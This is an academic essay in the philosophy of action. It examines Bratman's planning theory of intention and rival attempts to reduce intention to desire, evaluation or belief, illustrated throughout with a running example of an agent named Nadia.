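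Premise 1 also limits the argument to creatures that plan. Bratman allows that a desire-belief account may be adequate for cats, which act with a purpose but perhaps do not plan. His argument therefore does not assume that something must always connect desire and belief to movement. If someone unexpectedly throws him a ball and he catches it, the catch is voluntary, but he is unsure whether it involves an intention. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whom Bratman was answering in 1994, held that every voluntary action has an intention among its causes. If so, intention would be far more common than planning, and planning could no longer explain what is special about intention.

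### Hitting a target without intending to

If planning explains what intention is, we need to know which of a person's actions belong to her plan. The *Simple View*, which sounds like a truism, says that whoever does something intentionally intends to do it. It treats intention as distinct from desire and belief, but it also implies that Nadia's plan contains everything she does intentionally. Bratman uses three video games to argue that some of what a person does intentionally is not part of her plan.

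In the first game, a skilful player guides a missile towards a target, but the game is hard and he doubts that he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He wanted to hit it and success depended on his skill, so he hit it intentionally. Philosophers who think that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it can already reject the Simple View, because the player had no such belief. Bratman rejects that requirement and accepts that the player may have intended to hit the target.

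The second game has two machines, each with its own target. The player is ambidextrous and plays both at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally, since failing at one game does not make his success at the other accidental. If he intended to hit target 1, he also intended to hit target 2, because he tried equally hard at both and was equally doubtful about both. So far he can consistently have both intentions, since nothing prevents him from hitting both targets.

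The third game links the machines. The player knows that he can hit either target but not both, and that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both at once. There is a prize for hitting either one. He decides to play both, and again he hits target 1 through his skill.

Playing both is a sensible strategy. Suppose he has a probability *p* of being on course to hit each target, that playing one game does not affect his play at the other, and that he wins nothing whenever he is on course to hit both. Then:

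Chance of a prize with one game = *p*

Chance of a prize with both games = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.3, he has a 30 per cent chance with one game and a 42 per cent chance with both. Playing both is better whenever *p* is below one half, meaning he is more likely to miss a given target than to hit it.

Bratman's conclusion follows in a few steps:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. His attitudes to the two targets are alike, so if he intends to hit target 1, he also intends to hit target 2.
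3. He knows that he cannot hit both, so intending to hit each would violate strong consistency and make him irrational.
4. He is not irrational.
5. So he does not intend to hit target 1.
6. So a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it, and the Simple View is false.

In the third game, the player watches target 1, corrects his aim by it, and stops trying to hit it because he sees that he has hit that very target. This looks like intentionally hitting target 1 if anything does. A defender of the Simple View might reply that he intentionally hits only *one of the two*. That would be right if he had instead fired a single shot at two targets standing close together.

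### What a plan leaves out

The player must intend something, and Bratman suggests that he may intend to *try* to hit each target, or to hit target 1 if he can. Hitting target 1 is then within what Bratman calls the *motivational potential* of the player's intention, meaning that he can do it intentionally while carrying out that intention. Bratman uses the term for what people can do intentionally without intending to do it, and he admits that it does not explain when an action is of this kind.

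The gap between doing something intentionally and intending to do it is wider than the games suggest. In an example of Gilbert Harman's, a driver squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing she will scratch the next car. She scratches it intentionally, but she does not intend to. If she somehow missed it, as Bratman puts it, she would not come back with sandpaper. She does not try to work out how to scratch the car, and she would happily take a course that avoided it. Ordinary speakers seem to draw the same distinction. *Contrastive Intentions* (Peet, 2023) reports Joshua Knobe's finding that people who were happy to say that someone brought about a foreseen side effect intentionally mostly avoided saying that the person intended it.

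Bratman's explanation is that we use the word "intentionally" partly to hold people responsible, and the driver can't escape blame by saying she had no wish to scratch the car. When we ask what she intends, we want to know what she will plan for and pursue. If we assumed that she intended everything she did intentionally, we would credit her with an intention to scratch the car that plays none of the usual roles. We would also have to say that the player in the third game has inconsistent intentions, notices the inconsistency and feels no pressure to revise them. Premise 2 of the argument for irreducibility depends on intentions having regular effects, so Bratman has to reject the Simple View to keep that premise.

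The games do not count against the desire-belief reduction, because someone who explains intentional action by desire and belief can agree that the player hit target 1 intentionally without intending to.

### The case for intending both

Critics of the Simple View have also used routine actions, such as changing gear while driving, as counterexamples, though these are a weaker test of the view than the linked games. In *The Simple View again*, McCann (2011) replies that it is not at all obvious that the driver lacks the intention to change gear. He also points out that the driver did not think she was unable to change gear, so the example does not bear directly on Bratman's point about rationality.

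Defenders such as McCann can answer that the player does intend to hit each target, and that he is rational to do so. Núñez gives several reasons for this answer. One is that nobody can try to do something without intending to do it, so if it is rational to try for each target, it is rational to intend to hit each. Bratman would deny that trying requires intending. Another reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that to intend something is just to have it as a settled object of pursuit, and the player has settled on pursuing each target. He looks for ways to hit target 1, steers towards it and corrects his mistakes. If a state's role makes it the state it is, as premise 5 says, there is good reason to count his attitude to target 1 as an intention.

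Bratman answers that the player's attitude lacks one of the roles of an intention. An intention to hit target 1 would rule out anything the player believed incompatible with hitting it, but his actual attitude doesn't rule out aiming at target 2. Both sides can agree on these facts, so part of their disagreement is over whether the word "intention" better fits pursuit or planning. But the difference between the two matters in practice. The player is pursuing target 1, yet he would be foolish to promise a friend the prize from that machine, whereas Nadia is in a position to promise Omar that she will be at lunch.

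Speaks raises a different worry. Someone who writes a long book may reasonably believe every sentence in it and also believe that it contains a mistake. If it can be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true, perhaps it can also be rational to have intentions that one cannot carry out together. Bratman's qualifier "other things equal" allows for such cases, but he denies that the games are such cases, because the player can pursue the prize just as well by trying for each target without intending to hit both.

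Núñez shows that McCann's side need not give up consistency altogether. The proposed replacement, *End-Intention Consistency*, forbids an agent who intends *e* to intend *e\** as well if she believes that *intending* *e\** would prevent *e*. The player satisfies this norm. He believes that hitting target 2 would prevent him from hitting target 1, but he does not believe that merely intending to hit target 2 would do so, since he will probably miss. Nadia would violate the norm if she intended to take the 2.30 train, because she knows that she would then take it and miss the dentist. The two norms have the same implications for ordinary appointments, which people can expect to keep if they intend to, but different implications when success is doubtful.

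The weaker norm also applies to intentions but not to desires. A dieter may want to lose weight, want cake, and believe that wanting cake will ruin the diet. He is not irrational merely for having both desires. Bratman's argument for irreducibility can therefore use the weaker norm if strong consistency turns out to be too strict.

Peet defends the Simple View by proposing that people intend to do one thing *rather than* another. The player intends to hit target 1 rather than neither, and to hit target 2 rather than neither. These intentions do not conflict or add up to an intention to hit both, since hitting both is not a possible outcome. But Peet accepts that such intentions need not screen out incompatible options or lead the agent to pursue what she intends. Peet also grants that the Simple View is strictly false if "intention" refers only to full commitments. These concessions leave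 Bratman's account of what belongs in a plan largely intact.

### Would an unlimited agent need plans?

Bratman asks why people decide in advance instead of waiting until it is time to act. At a quarter past one, with Omar in the middle of a story, Nadia would find it hard to compare trains and buses. If she decides on Wednesday, she can compare them calmly and then act on that decision when she is in a hurry.

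Nadia should leave some of the plan open because her knowledge is limited. On Wednesday she doesn't know what the others at the meeting will propose, so a speech written then would be mostly guesswork. She should settle early the details other people need to know, such as when she will arrive, and leave until later the ones she expects to learn more about. Once she has settled something, she also has reason to keep it settled. If she reopens Monday's decision, she may have to rearrange everything that depends on it, including the lunch and the journey home.

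Bratman says only that the need for planning comes "in part" from limits of this kind. Suppose Nadia could deliberate instantly and without effort, though she still could not see into the future or into other minds. She would need very little to coordinate with herself. She could work out the best course for all of Friday again at every moment, and she would get the same answer unless something relevant changed or two courses were equally good. A tie would do her no harm, because once she had bought a train ticket, the train would be better than the bus, and her belief that she had bought it would be enough to keep her on course.

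Calculating faster would not help Nadia coordinate with Omar. Suppose there are two equally good cafés, one to the north and one to the south, and Nadia and Omar care only about meeting. If meeting is worth 1 and missing each other is worth 0, and Nadia gives probability *q* to Omar's going north, then going north is worth *q* to her and going south is worth 1 − *q*. She cannot work out *q* from this, because where Omar goes depends on where he expects her to go. One of them has to choose a café and tell the other. So even agents with unlimited powers of calculation would need some way of settling on one option among several.

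Nadia and Omar might not need a stable intention to keep the question settled afterwards. Once Nadia has said "north" and Omar believes her, going north is best for both of them, and their beliefs about each other will keep them to that choice however often they recalculate.

Real people cannot easily predict one another from desires and beliefs, because they know too little about one another. To predict where Nadia will be at lunchtime this way, Omar would have to know how much she cares about the budget, her brother and her teeth, and then repeat her deliberation himself. If she forms stable intentions, he only has to know what she has decided.

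## Attempts to build intention out of desires, evaluations or beliefs

Bratman's argument from planning does not rule out that some combination of desires and beliefs does everything an intention does. Philosophers have proposed several, which can all be tested on one case. Nadia has a free week in June, which she could spend in Lisbon or walking in the Pyrenees. The trips cost the same, she wants both equally, and she thinks neither is better. In March she settles on Lisbon, starts comparing flights and stops reading about mountain huts.

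Anyone who wants to reduce Nadia's intention to desires, evaluations or beliefs has to say what changed in March and what keeps the change in place until June. They should also explain why it would be a mistake for her to intend both trips for the same week, and why she now has to look into a flight.

### Wanting something most and expecting to do it

Robert Audi's paper "Intending" (1973) was one of the first to spell out a complex condition by condition. Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, quotes the definition in full. In plainer words, a person intends to do A if and only if:

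1. she believes that she will do A, or that she probably will;
2. she wants to do A, and this want has not temporarily slipped her mind; and
3. no incompatible want, or group of such wants added together, is as strong as her want to do A, unless she has lost sight of the rival. She may have forgotten it for the moment, not realise that she has it, or have forgotten that it conflicts with doing A.

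On this definition, being committed to an action means expecting to do it and wanting to do it more than anything that conflicts with it. Nadia fails the third condition because she wants to walk in the Pyrenees as much as she wants to see Lisbon, and she knows that she has only one week. As long as the two desires are equally strong, she intends neither trip, even after telling all her friends that she is going to Lisbon.

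Audi could answer that the wants do not stay equal. Mintoff, in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, points out that, on Audi's account, anyone who adopts an intention comes to want that action more than any other. Nadia's want for Lisbon must then have grown in March. Audi's definition does not explain why it grew, but Tolvanen argues that those who think intentions are separate from beliefs and desires cannot explain any better why Nadia picks Lisbon. Her choice therefore does not refute Audi's account, though the months after it are harder to explain.

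Wayne Davis (1984) objected that Audi's conditions can all hold even when they are unrelated to one another. Someone pushes John out of a helicopter above a trout pond. John expects to frighten the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to frighten the fish. Audi had knowingly accepted a similar result for a person who wants to insult someone and expects an involuntary grimace to do it. Davis's view is more convincing because John has no steps to work out and no options to rule out, so nothing in his state resembles a plan.

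On Davis's own definition, a person intends that something will happen if and only if she believes that it will, and believes this because she desires it and thinks her desire will move her to bring it about. "Because" covers both what causes the belief and what the person takes as grounds for it. John does not meet this definition, since he expects to hit the water because he is falling. Davis does not need to compare the strengths of desires, as Audi does, because nobody can expect to act on a desire that she thinks a stronger one will defeat.

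But in early March Nadia has no more reason to expect her wish for Lisbon to move her than her wish for the Pyrenees. Once she has decided, her decision gives her an excellent reason. Davis's definition then fits her, but the belief it requires looks like a report of her decision rather than part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related objection that the belief merely registers what the person is up to, while an earlier desire provides all the motivation.

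Mele challenged the link between intending and wanting most with an example that doesn't depend on equally strong desires. Alan is more strongly moved to humiliate Carl at this evening's party than not to, and he knows himself well enough to think he probably will. He then decides to resist this desire. On Audi's definition, he still intends to humiliate Carl, although he has just decided against it. Tolvanen reports two replies from Michael Ridge. First, Alan may intend to humiliate Carl while having a second-order attitude (one about his own desires) that opposes his desire to do so. Second, if Alan did humiliate Carl, nobody would believe his claim that he had never intended to. But what the guests would say in the evening is poor evidence of what Alan intended in the morning. And if the second-order attitude is itself an intention, Ridge has to say that Alan intends both to humiliate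 Carl and not to.

### A desire to leave the question alone

Ridge agreed with Bratman that a person can want something most without being settled on it. "Humean Intentions" (1998), which takes its name from David Hume's view that reason alone never moves anyone to act, therefore adds a further desire. On Ridge's definition, a person intends to do A if and only if:

1. she desires to do A;
2. she does not believe that doing A is beyond her control;
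3. her desire is predominant, meaning that there is nothing she desires at least as much, does not think beyond her control, and believes she must forgo in order to do A; and
4. she desires not to deliberate any more about whether to do A unless new and relevant information turns up.

Ridge can now offer an explanation of each role that intentions play. The fourth condition explains their stability. Ridge's definition of desire explains means-end reasoning. On this definition, to desire something is either to be disposed to do whatever one believes necessary for it, or to be disposed to feel pleasure on coming to believe that it is the case. The third condition explains consistency, since two trips that Nadia knows to be incompatible cannot both be what she wants most.

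Ridge's definition makes the consistency requirement too strong. It implies that Nadia *cannot* intend both trips if she sees that they clash. Bratman claimed only that intending both would be irrational, and people can have irrational intentions.

The fourth condition gives intentions less stability than it seems to. Suppose that in March Nadia came to want to go to Lisbon slightly more than to the Pyrenees. In April a friend shows her some photographs of the Pyrenees. She learns nothing new from them, but she now wants to go there slightly more than to Lisbon. Her desire not to deliberate may stop her from reconsidering. But her desire to go to Lisbon is no longer predominant, so by Ridge's third condition she no longer intends to go there, even though she hasn't reconsidered.

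Tolvanen finds two more gaps. Ridge does not require the desire not to deliberate to be strong, so a person might have it and still be kept awake by a stronger desire to go on deliberating. Ridge could fix this by requiring the desire not to deliberate to be predominant too. The other gap comes from Ridge's definition of desire, under which someone desires to stop deliberating if she would merely be pleased to find that she had stopped. Such a person may still deliberate all night.

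Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, shares Ridge's aim but objects to his adding a desire not to deliberate further. When people want something, they attend to whatever would help or hinder it. Someone who wanted not to deliberate would therefore watch for signs that she was deliberating and look for ways to stop. This does happen to people with a deadline, who tell themselves to stop second-guessing, but people who have decided usually just stop thinking about it. A person with a free afternoon may not care whether she deliberates further, and on Ridge's definition she could not then intend anything.

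Ridge may have renamed commitment rather than reduced it. If a desire is any disposition to act, the desire not to deliberate is nearly the same as the disposition not to reconsider, which Bratman had already described. Tolvanen observes that both sides agree that intentions involve dispositions and disagree only about which states of mind underlie them. If a desire must also draw attention and be able to frustrate the person who has it, Ridge's definition makes a substantive claim, but Sinhababu's examples count against it. Ridge also recommends a general strategy of adding beliefs and desires whenever a critic finds a role that the existing ones don't fill. This strategy is hard to defeat, but adding a desire only to meet an objection does little to show that people have it.

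### A desire in the right position

Sinhababu tries to manage without any special desire about deliberation. A person intends that something will happen if, for some behaviour and some situation:

1. she desires that it happen;
2. she believes that the situation will arise, and that the behaviour would then make the thing more likely; and
3. if she came to believe that the situation had arrived, this desire and belief would make her begin the behaviour without any more practical reasoning.

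The intention is the desire itself, and the other conditions describe its position in her mind. For Nadia, the situation is the morning of the flight and the behaviour is setting off for the airport. The behaviour only has to make the result more likely, so a basketball player taking a last-second shot from beyond halfway can intend to score while knowing that the shot will probably miss.

A desire moves someone to act with a force that Sinhababu calculates as follows:

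Motivational force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability of satisfying it

Say that Nadia's desire for a holiday in Lisbon has a strength of 10, and that setting off for the airport would raise her chance of having one from 0 to 0.9. The desire then has a force of 9 (10 × 0.9). If the figures for the Pyrenees are the same, neither desire would prevail on the morning of departure, so she intends neither trip. Tolvanen suggests that a further desire to go to Lisbon could break the tie, perhaps one that arose because she happened to be thinking about Lisbon.

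Sinhababu uses beliefs about the future to explain why intending one thing rules out intending its rivals. Suppose Nadia has no desire to see Lisbon but is convinced that she will want to go one week in June, and that she will go. She would not plan to spend that week in the mountains, because she would expect to be in Lisbon. People who intend something usually come to believe that they will do it, and Sinhababu holds that this belief rules out other plans in the same way. People do sometimes have inconsistent intentions, as when Tim intends to sit in a cinema from six to eight and to be at a restaurant at seven. On Sinhababu's view, Tim also has inconsistent beliefs about his evening, and such cases are rare because people seldom believe contradictions.

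Tolvanen points out that Sinhababu allows intentions without any such belief, and that on his account these intentions should not rule out any other options. Yet if Nadia's airline cancels so many flights that she doubts she will reach Lisbon, she still does not book a mountain hut. Sinhababu could reply that she believes she will at least *set off* for Lisbon. That reply fits Nadia's case, but it works less well for Bratman's forgetful cyclist, who doubts that he will even remember to try to stop at the bookshop.

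Sinhababu explains means-end reasoning by the same pull on attention that counted against Ridge's view. A person locked out of her house starts to think about windows she had ignored for years. Nadia's desire for Lisbon keeps her attention on flights, and her belief that a flight would get her there turns that desire into a desire to book one. This explains well why people usually look for means, but not why Nadia would be at fault if she still intended to go and had done nothing about a flight by the last day she could buy a ticket. Sinhababu acknowledges that the account does not cover what makes action rational, so the norms that Bratman stressed remain unexplained.

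Sinhababu thinks the stability of intentions needs little explanation. Like most beliefs, they stay in place until something causes people to reconsider them. For example, Susie has resolved to leave Robert tonight, knowing exactly how he will look and plead. When he pleads, she changes her mind, though she has learned nothing new. Seeing him strengthens her desire in a way that expecting it did not. Sinhababu says stable intentions consist of stable desires. A man in a pie-eating contest may give up his intention to eat three pies as the first one fills him, but Nancy Pelosi kept her intention to establish universal health care through many setbacks.

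These examples show why some intentions last longer than others, which Bratman's theory doesn't obviously explain. But they do not explain Nadia's case, because her desires were initially equally strong. Tolvanen notes that, on Sinhababu's view, an intention lasts only while the third condition keeps holding. So if the Pyrenees attract Nadia slightly more on a sunny Tuesday, she stops intending to go to Lisbon, and on Wednesday she may intend to again. It seems more accurate to say that she intended to go to Lisbon throughout and was tempted on Tuesday. Sinhababu can cite people who change their minds about a drink several times between the table and the bar. Their intentions may well be as changeable as their desires, but Nadia has been making plans based on her intention for a month.

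Her belief that she will be in Lisbon cannot easily keep the desire stable either, since followers of Hume generally deny that beliefs control desires. In a 2017 version of the account, Sinhababu adds that the desire and the belief must be "combined". King (2018), in *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, asks how they combine and calls for a clearer account of what an intention is. Tolvanen doubts that anything would distinguish the combined pair from the separate intention it was meant to replace if the pair behaved as a single unit and stayed stable while the desire in it grew stronger or weaker.

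Sinhababu's claim is more modest than the title of the 2013 paper suggests. It concerns how human minds happen to produce intentions, and is compatible with the possibility that other creatures, including artificial ones built the way Bratman describes, might have intentions made of something else. But if Sinhababu's conditions are sufficient for intending, the strong claim that intentions are never complexes of desires and beliefs is false.

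### Davidson's all-out judgement

Davidson (1978) begins "Intending" with a man who intends to build a squirrel house. He may never have deliberated about it and may never do anything towards it. Davidson calls this "pure intending". Davidson's 1963 theory explained intentions by redescribing actions, but pure intending involves no action to redescribe.

Davidson saw that pure intending bears on ordinary action too, because almost everything people do takes time. When the man has cut the first board, the finished house is still in the future, and his relation to it is much the same as before he picked up the saw. If he was in a state of intending then, he presumably still is.

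Davidson holds that this state is the all-out judgement that the action is desirable. A judgement about a future trip to Lisbon cannot concern one particular trip, because the trip does not exist yet, and many possible trips there would be miserable. Davidson therefore holds that the agent judges in light of her beliefs about the future, so Nadia judges that going is desirable given how she expects things to turn out.

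It is doubtful whether this is a reduction. Davidson placed these judgements in the same family as desires, but Tolvanen classes the 1978 account as non-reductive. So does Hossein Khani's *Davidson on Pure Intending* (2021), which treats a pure intention as an irreducible state of the person. Davidson's account still makes intending a way of evaluating, and the example of Nadia's holiday can test that claim.

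Bratman's objection from ties applies to Nadia's choice between Lisbon and the Pyrenees as it did to her trains. If an all-out judgement must rank one trip first, she intends neither, and if it need only rank a trip no lower than its rivals, she intends both. Davidson's rule that nobody can intend what she believes impossible does not prevent the second result, because it applies to each intention separately, and Nadia believes that she can take either trip, though not both in one week. We have to consider the two intentions together to find that they violate Bratman's requirement that rational intentions combine.

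Eugene Chislenko (2016) defends the stricter version. On this view, Nadia cannot decide while she thinks the trips equally good, but she can let herself drift until one of them stands out, just as an ass that wanders about will end up nearer to one bale of hay. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that this works only where a small advantage is enough to break the tie. Two holidays as different as a city and a mountain range may be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as equal. If so, a free breakfast in Lisbon would not make Lisbon better than the Pyrenees, yet Nadia can still decide between them.

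In *Davidson's Theory of Intention* (first published in 1985), Bratman traced the difficulties to a narrow view of what intentions do in practical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives reason to doubt this diagnosis. An all-out judgement can serve as a premise in reasoning about means. If Nadia judges that she ought to go to Lisbon and that flying is the way to get there, she can conclude that she ought to fly. Her memory might also preserve the judgement from March to June. The real difficulty for Davidson is therefore with choices that the agent's evaluations leave open.

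Tenenbaum and others have tried to save the evaluative approach by distinguishing several ways of representing an action as one to be done, only one of which amounts to intending. This could accommodate both ties between options and weakness of will. But the approach then needs an account of how that way of representing an action differs from the others. Saying that it is how we represent the option we have settled on would be circular, because settling on an option is what the theory is meant to explain.

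### Deciding as coming to believe

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to go to Lisbon, but I might not go". The ordinary way to express the intention is simply "I am going to Lisbon", which sounds like a statement of belief. *Cognitivism* about intention holds that an intention is, or includes, a belief about what one will do, and that norms on intention derive from norms on belief. Its defenders disagree about which beliefs qualify:

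- Harman at first took an intention to be a conclusion of practical reasoning. But people sometimes intend things on a whim, and Harman's later version looks at what the belief can do. It is a belief about one's action that can guide and motivate that action through practical thought.
- David Velleman (1989) described an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true. A desire for it to come true motivates the expectation, and the expectation represents itself as being of this kind. People act on such expectations because they want to know what they are doing.
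- Kieran Setiya (2007) holds that to intend to do something is to have a "desire-like belief" that one is "hereby" going to do it. The belief is like a desire in that it moves the person to act, and "hereby" makes it refer to itself.

Harman and Setiya do not offer these accounts as reductions, and Harman regarded intentions as basic states. But if a belief could play the role of an intention, the case for a third kind of state alongside belief and desire would be much weaker.

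Cognitivists can explain how Nadia could intend to take one of the two holidays without wanting it more or thinking it better than the other. In March, she could come to believe that she will go to Lisbon or that she will go to the Pyrenees, and either belief would make itself true. Intending both trips would involve contradictory beliefs, because she knows she has only one week.

But Nadia has no evidence for either belief when she adopts it. Grice complained that this makes a decision "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Harman and Velleman reply that she does not need evidence beforehand if she knows that the belief will be true once she has it, because she will have enough evidence then. Critics compare this to faith. A walker might know that he could leap a chasm if only he believed he could, but it is far from clear that he may therefore believe it. Setiya answers that intentions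 are exempt from the usual demand for evidence only in certain cases, perhaps where the person knows how to do the thing in question, as Nadia knows how to catch a plane.

Bratman objects that Velleman's account would also make people inclined to act on beliefs that are not intentions. Nadia, for example, may fully expect to mispronounce the street names in Lisbon without intending to. If a desire to know what she is doing motivates her to do what she expects, it should also motivate her to mispronounce them. Bratman calls this "the problem of promiscuity". Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the whole person, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that version is open to the same objection.

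Some people also seem to intend things without believing that they will do them. In Davidson's example, a man writes on a stack of paper, trying to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether he is succeeding. Harman and Velleman say that in such cases he intends only to try. Setiya instead weakens the belief requirement. He holds that someone who does something intentionally either believes she is doing it, is more confident of it than she would otherwise be, or is doing it by doing other things that meet one of these two conditions.

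Sinhababu answers with a story about Bridget, a girl who often bounces in her chair without meaning to. A wizard convinces her that if she ever intends to bounce, she will sit still and only seem to be bouncing. Then a demon appears that eats anyone who is not bouncing, and Bridget starts to bounce intentionally. The wizard was lying, so she really does bounce, but she is 99 per cent sure that she is sitting still. She would have been more confident that she was bouncing had she never formed the intention. Tolvanen defends Setiya's principle by pointing out that fear has already stopped the unintentional bouncing. We should therefore compare Bridget with a girl who is not bouncing at all, and Bridget is a little more confident that she is bouncing than that girl would be. This saves the principle, but Bridget is still only 1 per cent confident that she is bouncing, and a belief that weak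 could hardly rule out other plans.

### Whether norms on belief can govern plans

The most ambitious cognitivists hope to derive the demands on plans from demands on belief. They get consistency cheaply, as the two holidays showed. They derive means-end coherence in a few steps. Suppose Nadia must renew her passport before she can travel:

1. Nadia intends to go to Lisbon, so she believes that she will go.
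2. She believes that she will not go unless she renews her passport.
3. It follows from these beliefs that she will renew it.
4. If she does not believe that she will, she has missed an obvious and relevant consequence of what she believes.

As it stands, this proves too much, since Nadia need not intend everything her trip depends on, such as missing her cousin's birthday. Setiya therefore limits the requirement, much as Broome does, to steps the agent thinks will happen only because she now intends them, such as renewing the passport.

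Bratman objects that a person can be wrong about what she intends. Suppose Nadia intends to go to Lisbon and believes that she intends to renew her passport and will therefore do so, but she has no such intention. She sets aside no time for it and walks past the passport office without a thought. Her beliefs are consistent, since she expects to go to Lisbon, thinks the trip depends on her intending to renew the passport, and thinks she does intend to. Her intentions are incoherent because she intends the trip without intending the means to it, yet she violates none of the requirements on belief in the argument above.

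Setiya replies that Nadia must believe that she will renew her passport *because she now intends to*, not merely that it will be renewed. He holds that the practical requirement can be derived from this requirement on belief. The derivation also assumes that a false belief about one's own present intentions is a failure of theoretical reason. This is plausible up to a point, since people normally know what they intend without gathering evidence. But Nadia may remember deciding to renew her passport and not realise that the intention has lapsed. Her belief is then false, but it can still be rational because she has good evidence for it. Even if she is to blame for the mistake, it is a mistake about herself, whereas the original complaint was that she was doing nothing about her passport.

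Nadia can become coherent by giving up Lisbon, and nobody would think her irrational for that. But if her intention is a belief, she is giving up a belief, and people are not normally free to drop a well-supported belief because it has become inconvenient. The cognitivist can answer that her evidence for the belief was largely the intention itself, so the evidence disappears when she gives up the intention. But this makes intentions an unusual kind of belief, one that a person may abandon for reasons unrelated to its truth.

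Later cognitivists have moved in opposite directions. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing* (2018), accept the difference and attribute it to the reasoning behind the belief. They hold that intending to do something just is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This explains why Nadia does not intend to renew her passport, since she bases her belief that she will on what she thinks about herself and not on the reasons for renewing it. But their account doesn't show that she has to reach the belief by practical reasoning, as means-end coherence requires. Ties raise another difficulty. Nadia's practical reasoning supports Lisbon and the Pyrenees equally, and equal support for two incompatible conclusions would normally be grounds for believing neither.

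The more recent *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* tries to reduce practical reasoning to reasoning about what to believe, though it grants that deciding what to do looks quite different from weighing evidence. Davidson thought this difference was the strongest argument against identifying intention with belief. Nadia's reasons for going to Lisbon are the food and the sea, and neither looks like evidence that she will go. If such reasons turned out to be evidence, cognitivists would no longer need a special kind of reasoning to distinguish intentions from other beliefs. They would still have to explain why it counts as incoherence in one's plans to believe, on good grounds but falsely, that one intends the means.

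### What a reduction still has to explain

A successful reduction must allow that Nadia can settle on Lisbon while thinking the Pyrenees just as good, and that she can stay settled when her desires shift a little. It must explain why she ought to intend the means as well as why she usually does, and why she could intend both trips but would be at fault if she did. It must do this with desires and beliefs that we have reason to think she has, and that can be described without already saying that she is settled.

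Cognitivists have the best explanation of ties and of consistency, but their explanation of means-end coherence is incomplete, and they rely on beliefs that are less and less like other beliefs. Ridge recognizes that a desire-belief theory most needs something that keeps a question closed, but he describes it in terms very close to Bratman's.

Sinhababu's account comes closest to reducing intention to desire and belief, because it explains a good deal of how people plan using only features of desire that its opponents also accept. Sinhababu leaves out the norms by design. The account's main failure is that it cannot distinguish being tempted by the Pyrenees for an afternoon from having changed one's mind about Lisbon. A reductionist might still find a desire that makes this distinction. It would have to persist while Nadia's other desires varied in strength, and affect what she does without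 being just one more desire for Lisbon that she weighs against her desire for the Pyrenees.

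## Whether having decided is a reason to carry on

In April Nadia still intends to go to Lisbon, and a friend who prefers mountains asks her why. She can mention the food and the sea. It is less clear whether she can add "I've decided" as a further reason, beyond those that led her to decide, and either answer raises problems.

### If deciding adds a reason

Suppose that deciding to do something always gives a person some extra reason to do it. Nadia is considering driving home over a mountain pass in winter, on worn tyres, to save the price of a hotel. The reasons for driving have a weight of 8 and the reasons against it a weight of 10, so she ought to stay. She reasons badly and decides to drive. If her decision adds a weight of 3, the reasons for driving now total 11, and she has made a foolish drive reasonable just by deciding on it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the idea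 of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

Giving the decision less weight only makes the problem smaller. With a weight of 1, it no longer justifies the drive, but it would still justify any act that fell short by less than 1. A comparison with belief suggests that the right weight may be zero. If Nadia believed yesterday that it would snow and now wonders whether it will, she should look at the forecast again. Yesterday's belief is further evidence only as a sign of evidence she has since forgotten.

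Some philosophers still accept that deciding to do something can add a reason to do it. Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that a resolution gives a person such a reason, much as a promise does. The idea is not absurd, since even a promise to do something slightly foolish seems to create a reason to do it. But if Nadia makes a promise, the other person can refuse to release her, while she can release herself from a resolution whenever she likes.

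In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) tries to isolate what an intention contributes by considering one formed for no reason. Someone idly doodling in a coffee shop will stop as soon as a pleasant neighbour appears. But if the neighbour is obnoxious and the doodler carries on to avoid him, the doodler may not stop right away even when a spouse asks to leave. Alonso concludes that an intention on its own is less stable than philosophers usually think, and that endorsing reasons for it makes it more stable. However, the example leaves out one source of stability, because nothing else in the doodler's day depends on the doodle.

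Bratman avoids bootstrapping by denying that an intention is weighed alongside ordinary reasons for an action, which come from desires and beliefs. An intention instead provides what he calls a *framework reason*, which affects the options an agent considers, as Nadia's appointments did when she was choosing a way home. Its authority depends on how well planning in general serves the agent's rational desires.

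### If deciding adds nothing

If an intention has no weight of its own, it seems Nadia should drop it as soon as a slightly better option turns up. Davidson came close to accepting this when he described an intention for the future as "like an interim report" on what the agent now thinks desirable. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, asks why the perspective of the person who has to act should not determine what it is rational for her to do. If deliberating again in June would lead Nadia to give up Lisbon, her decision in March seems to have no authority over her.

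But planning would be of little use to her if every discount or nicer hotel room could send her back to change her bookings.

Bratman's first answer begins with the cost of thinking again. In one example, a person has chosen a play over a piano concert, and on reaching the theatre finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans, so it is worthwhile only if the gain from switching exceeds that cost. Suppose that the concert is worth 18 to her and that reconsidering would cost her 3:

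| Value of the play at the new price | Gain from switching to the concert | If she reconsidered | Is reconsidering worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | None | She would keep her plan | No |
| 17 | 1 | She would switch | No |
| 12 | 6 | She would switch | Yes |

In the first row, she keeps her plan because the play is still the better choice. In the third, she should reconsider. Having decided makes a difference only in the second row, where it is reasonable for her to see the play even though she would have chosen the concert if she had not already decided.

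### Judging habits instead of single decisions

The theatregoer cannot use such a table while standing on the pavement, because working out the gain from switching would require the thinking she wants to avoid. Bratman observes that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. They rely on habits that lead them to notice some changes and overlook others.

Bratman judges a habit of reconsideration by its expected long-run effect on how well the agent satisfies her rational desires. He considers a particular failure to reconsider reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. A habit is reasonable if it is good enough, even if it is not the best possible.

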